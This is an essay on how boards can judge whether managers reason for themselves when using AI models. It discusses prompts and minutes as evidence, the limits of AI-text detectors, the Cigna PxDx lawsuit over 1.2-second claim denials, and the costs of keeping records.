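In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about experts, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions better than investing in toll roads does, because a fire commander learns within minutes whether he was right, while an investment officer may wait ten years. So when an officer can't explain a decision about a road, the directors have less reason to trust her than a fire crew has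 to trust a commander who can't explain an order.

The board can still check a manager's record if she can't defend her hunches. If she records her judgment before seeing the model's output, the board will be able to tell, over enough cases, how good her hunches are. If she only becomes tongue-tied in front of twelve people, she could explain a decision in writing or to one director in private.

### Drafts, prompts and minutes

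Directors can compare a manager's explanation with the records of her work, of which her prompts to the model are often the most useful. If she asked what could make the contractor's earnings fall, read the answer and then questioned a figure in it, she was probably assessing the deal. If her only prompt asked for a board paper recommending the purchase, the model may have written every reason she gave, even though it did not persuade her. The prompts also show whether the model lacked the information she says it lacked.

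Errors left in a final document can also suggest that a manager did not check an AI model's output. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors*, notes that when two of Lanmar's three directors asked ChatGPT how to remove the third, it cited a nonexistent clause of the company's constitution. Anyone who looked up the clause would have discovered the error.

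Neely suggests that minutes should let a stranger distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. For the toll road, they might record that the model forecast 21,000 cars a day, that a director thought this too high because of the planned railway, and that the board approved a lower price. A reader could then see what the directors added. Minutes stating that the board "considered the AI analysis and, after discussion, approved the purchase" would not show whether the directors had reasoned for themselves, because anyone who knew what minutes should contain could write that. Neely admits that there is little evidence from the courts, and no judge has yet made this test a rule.

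Software that detects AI-written text is of little use here, however accurate it becomes, because it can only show who wrote the words. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Newer ones are much better, and Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages. But suppose half of managers mirror a model, and 90% of them let it write their memos, as do 60% of managers who judge for themselves. Correctly finding that a model wrote a manager's memo would then raise the chance that she is mirroring it from 50% to just 60%. A manager can also mirror a model's recommendation in her own words.

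### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The time a person spends on a decision looks like more objective evidence, and a lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna may show how much that time can prove. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a Cigna system called PxDx, which picks out claims in which the treatment doesn't match an approved diagnosis. A company doctor then signs the denials. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor said. Internal documents indicated that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

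According to the same records, one doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, that would take 20 hours. Even a full working month of 170 hours would have given her only about ten seconds per claim. So if the count is right, she can't have studied most of the patients' records, whatever the exact average was.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over health plans governed by ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Cigna did not dispute that it was acting as a fiduciary. The plans said a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx.

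*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plans' wording could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In discussing a California law that reserves such denials for qualified professionals, he added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the system.

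The 1.2 seconds is the patients' allegation, not a finding by Drozd. He had to assume that their account was true because he was deciding whether the case could continue. He also dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna's record of its process helped it against three of the six patients, who could not challenge PxDx at all. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and there were no such letters for their claims.

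Cigna gives a different account of the doctors' work. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of covered treatment. Claims without a qualifying diagnosis code went to medical directors, who could approve a denial if they agreed with it after looking at the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna says the directors could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical literature, and that they would reverse a denial on appeal if a patient supplied evidence of medical need. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to help determine whether some treatments were medically necessary. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little, because a simple matching rule can replace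 a doctor's judgment as completely as an AI model can.

Cigna's main argument deserves serious consideration, and resembles the defence of a fund whose adviser automatically applies the fund's own voting policy. If a policy covers a blood test for some diagnoses and not for others, a doctor may need only a moment to compare two codes, because the people who wrote the policy have already made the judgment. But the plans promised a decision by a medical director, and her signature adds nothing if she would have signed whatever the system sent her. The patients would have a stronger case if they could show that doctors approved almost every denial, or approved denials with obvious mistakes.

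The average also doesn't show how the doctor divided her time among requests. If she spent a minute on one request in every hundred, the other 99 would have averaged about 0.6 seconds. She might have chosen the doubtful cases for longer review, or opened a few files at random. A board that logs how long its manager keeps a paper open has a similar problem, and the manager may also have read a printed copy.

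The court has not yet resolved any of this. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, together with lawyers in a similar case in Connecticut, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the patients have until 29 October to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

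### What the records cost

By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A board that saves every draft and prompt should expect an opponent's lawyers to read them. Bell foresees an "avalanche of discovery" (the compulsory exchange of documents before a trial) from directors who type questions into AI models out of curiosity. Lawyers could cross-examine the directors about what they asked.

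This could discourage the questions a board wants its manager to ask. "What is the worst thing about this deal?" is a sensible prompt, but if the deal fails, a claimant will present it as proof that the manager had doubts. A cautious manager might stop asking, or ask on her own phone, where the board can't see the record.

Recording meetings has similar effects. Some boards already use AI to transcribe their discussions and draft the minutes. Bell notes that minutes need only cover the main points of discussion and the broad reasons for decisions, and he warns that full transcripts may discourage debate. Directors may worry that shareholders will obtain the recording, that the company will lose the confidentiality of its legal advice, or that the AI's draft will contain things nobody said. A director who fears that a half-formed objection will appear in court may keep it to herself, so recording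 meetings to get better evidence of disagreement could suppress some of it.

Vendors offer deletion as one solution. Govenda advertises a tool that turns a transcript into minutes and then deletes the transcript. That protects candour, but the board can no longer check the minutes against what people said.

Keeping few records has risks, though it can help directors in court. The thin record in *Bekier* helped Star's non-executive directors, but the judge still criticised them. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* reports his observation that the minutes did not show them "actively pressing management with difficult questions". If any of them had done so, they could not have used the minutes to prove it.

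A board can avoid much of the expense of a transcript by keeping a short note on each large decision instead. The manager would state what the model recommended, what she checked herself, her second choice and what would change her mind. The secretary would add the directors' main questions, without naming who asked them, and the manager's answers. A model could draft the manager's part in seconds, but she would still have to answer questions about it. The directors could also later compare her actions with what she had said would change her mind.
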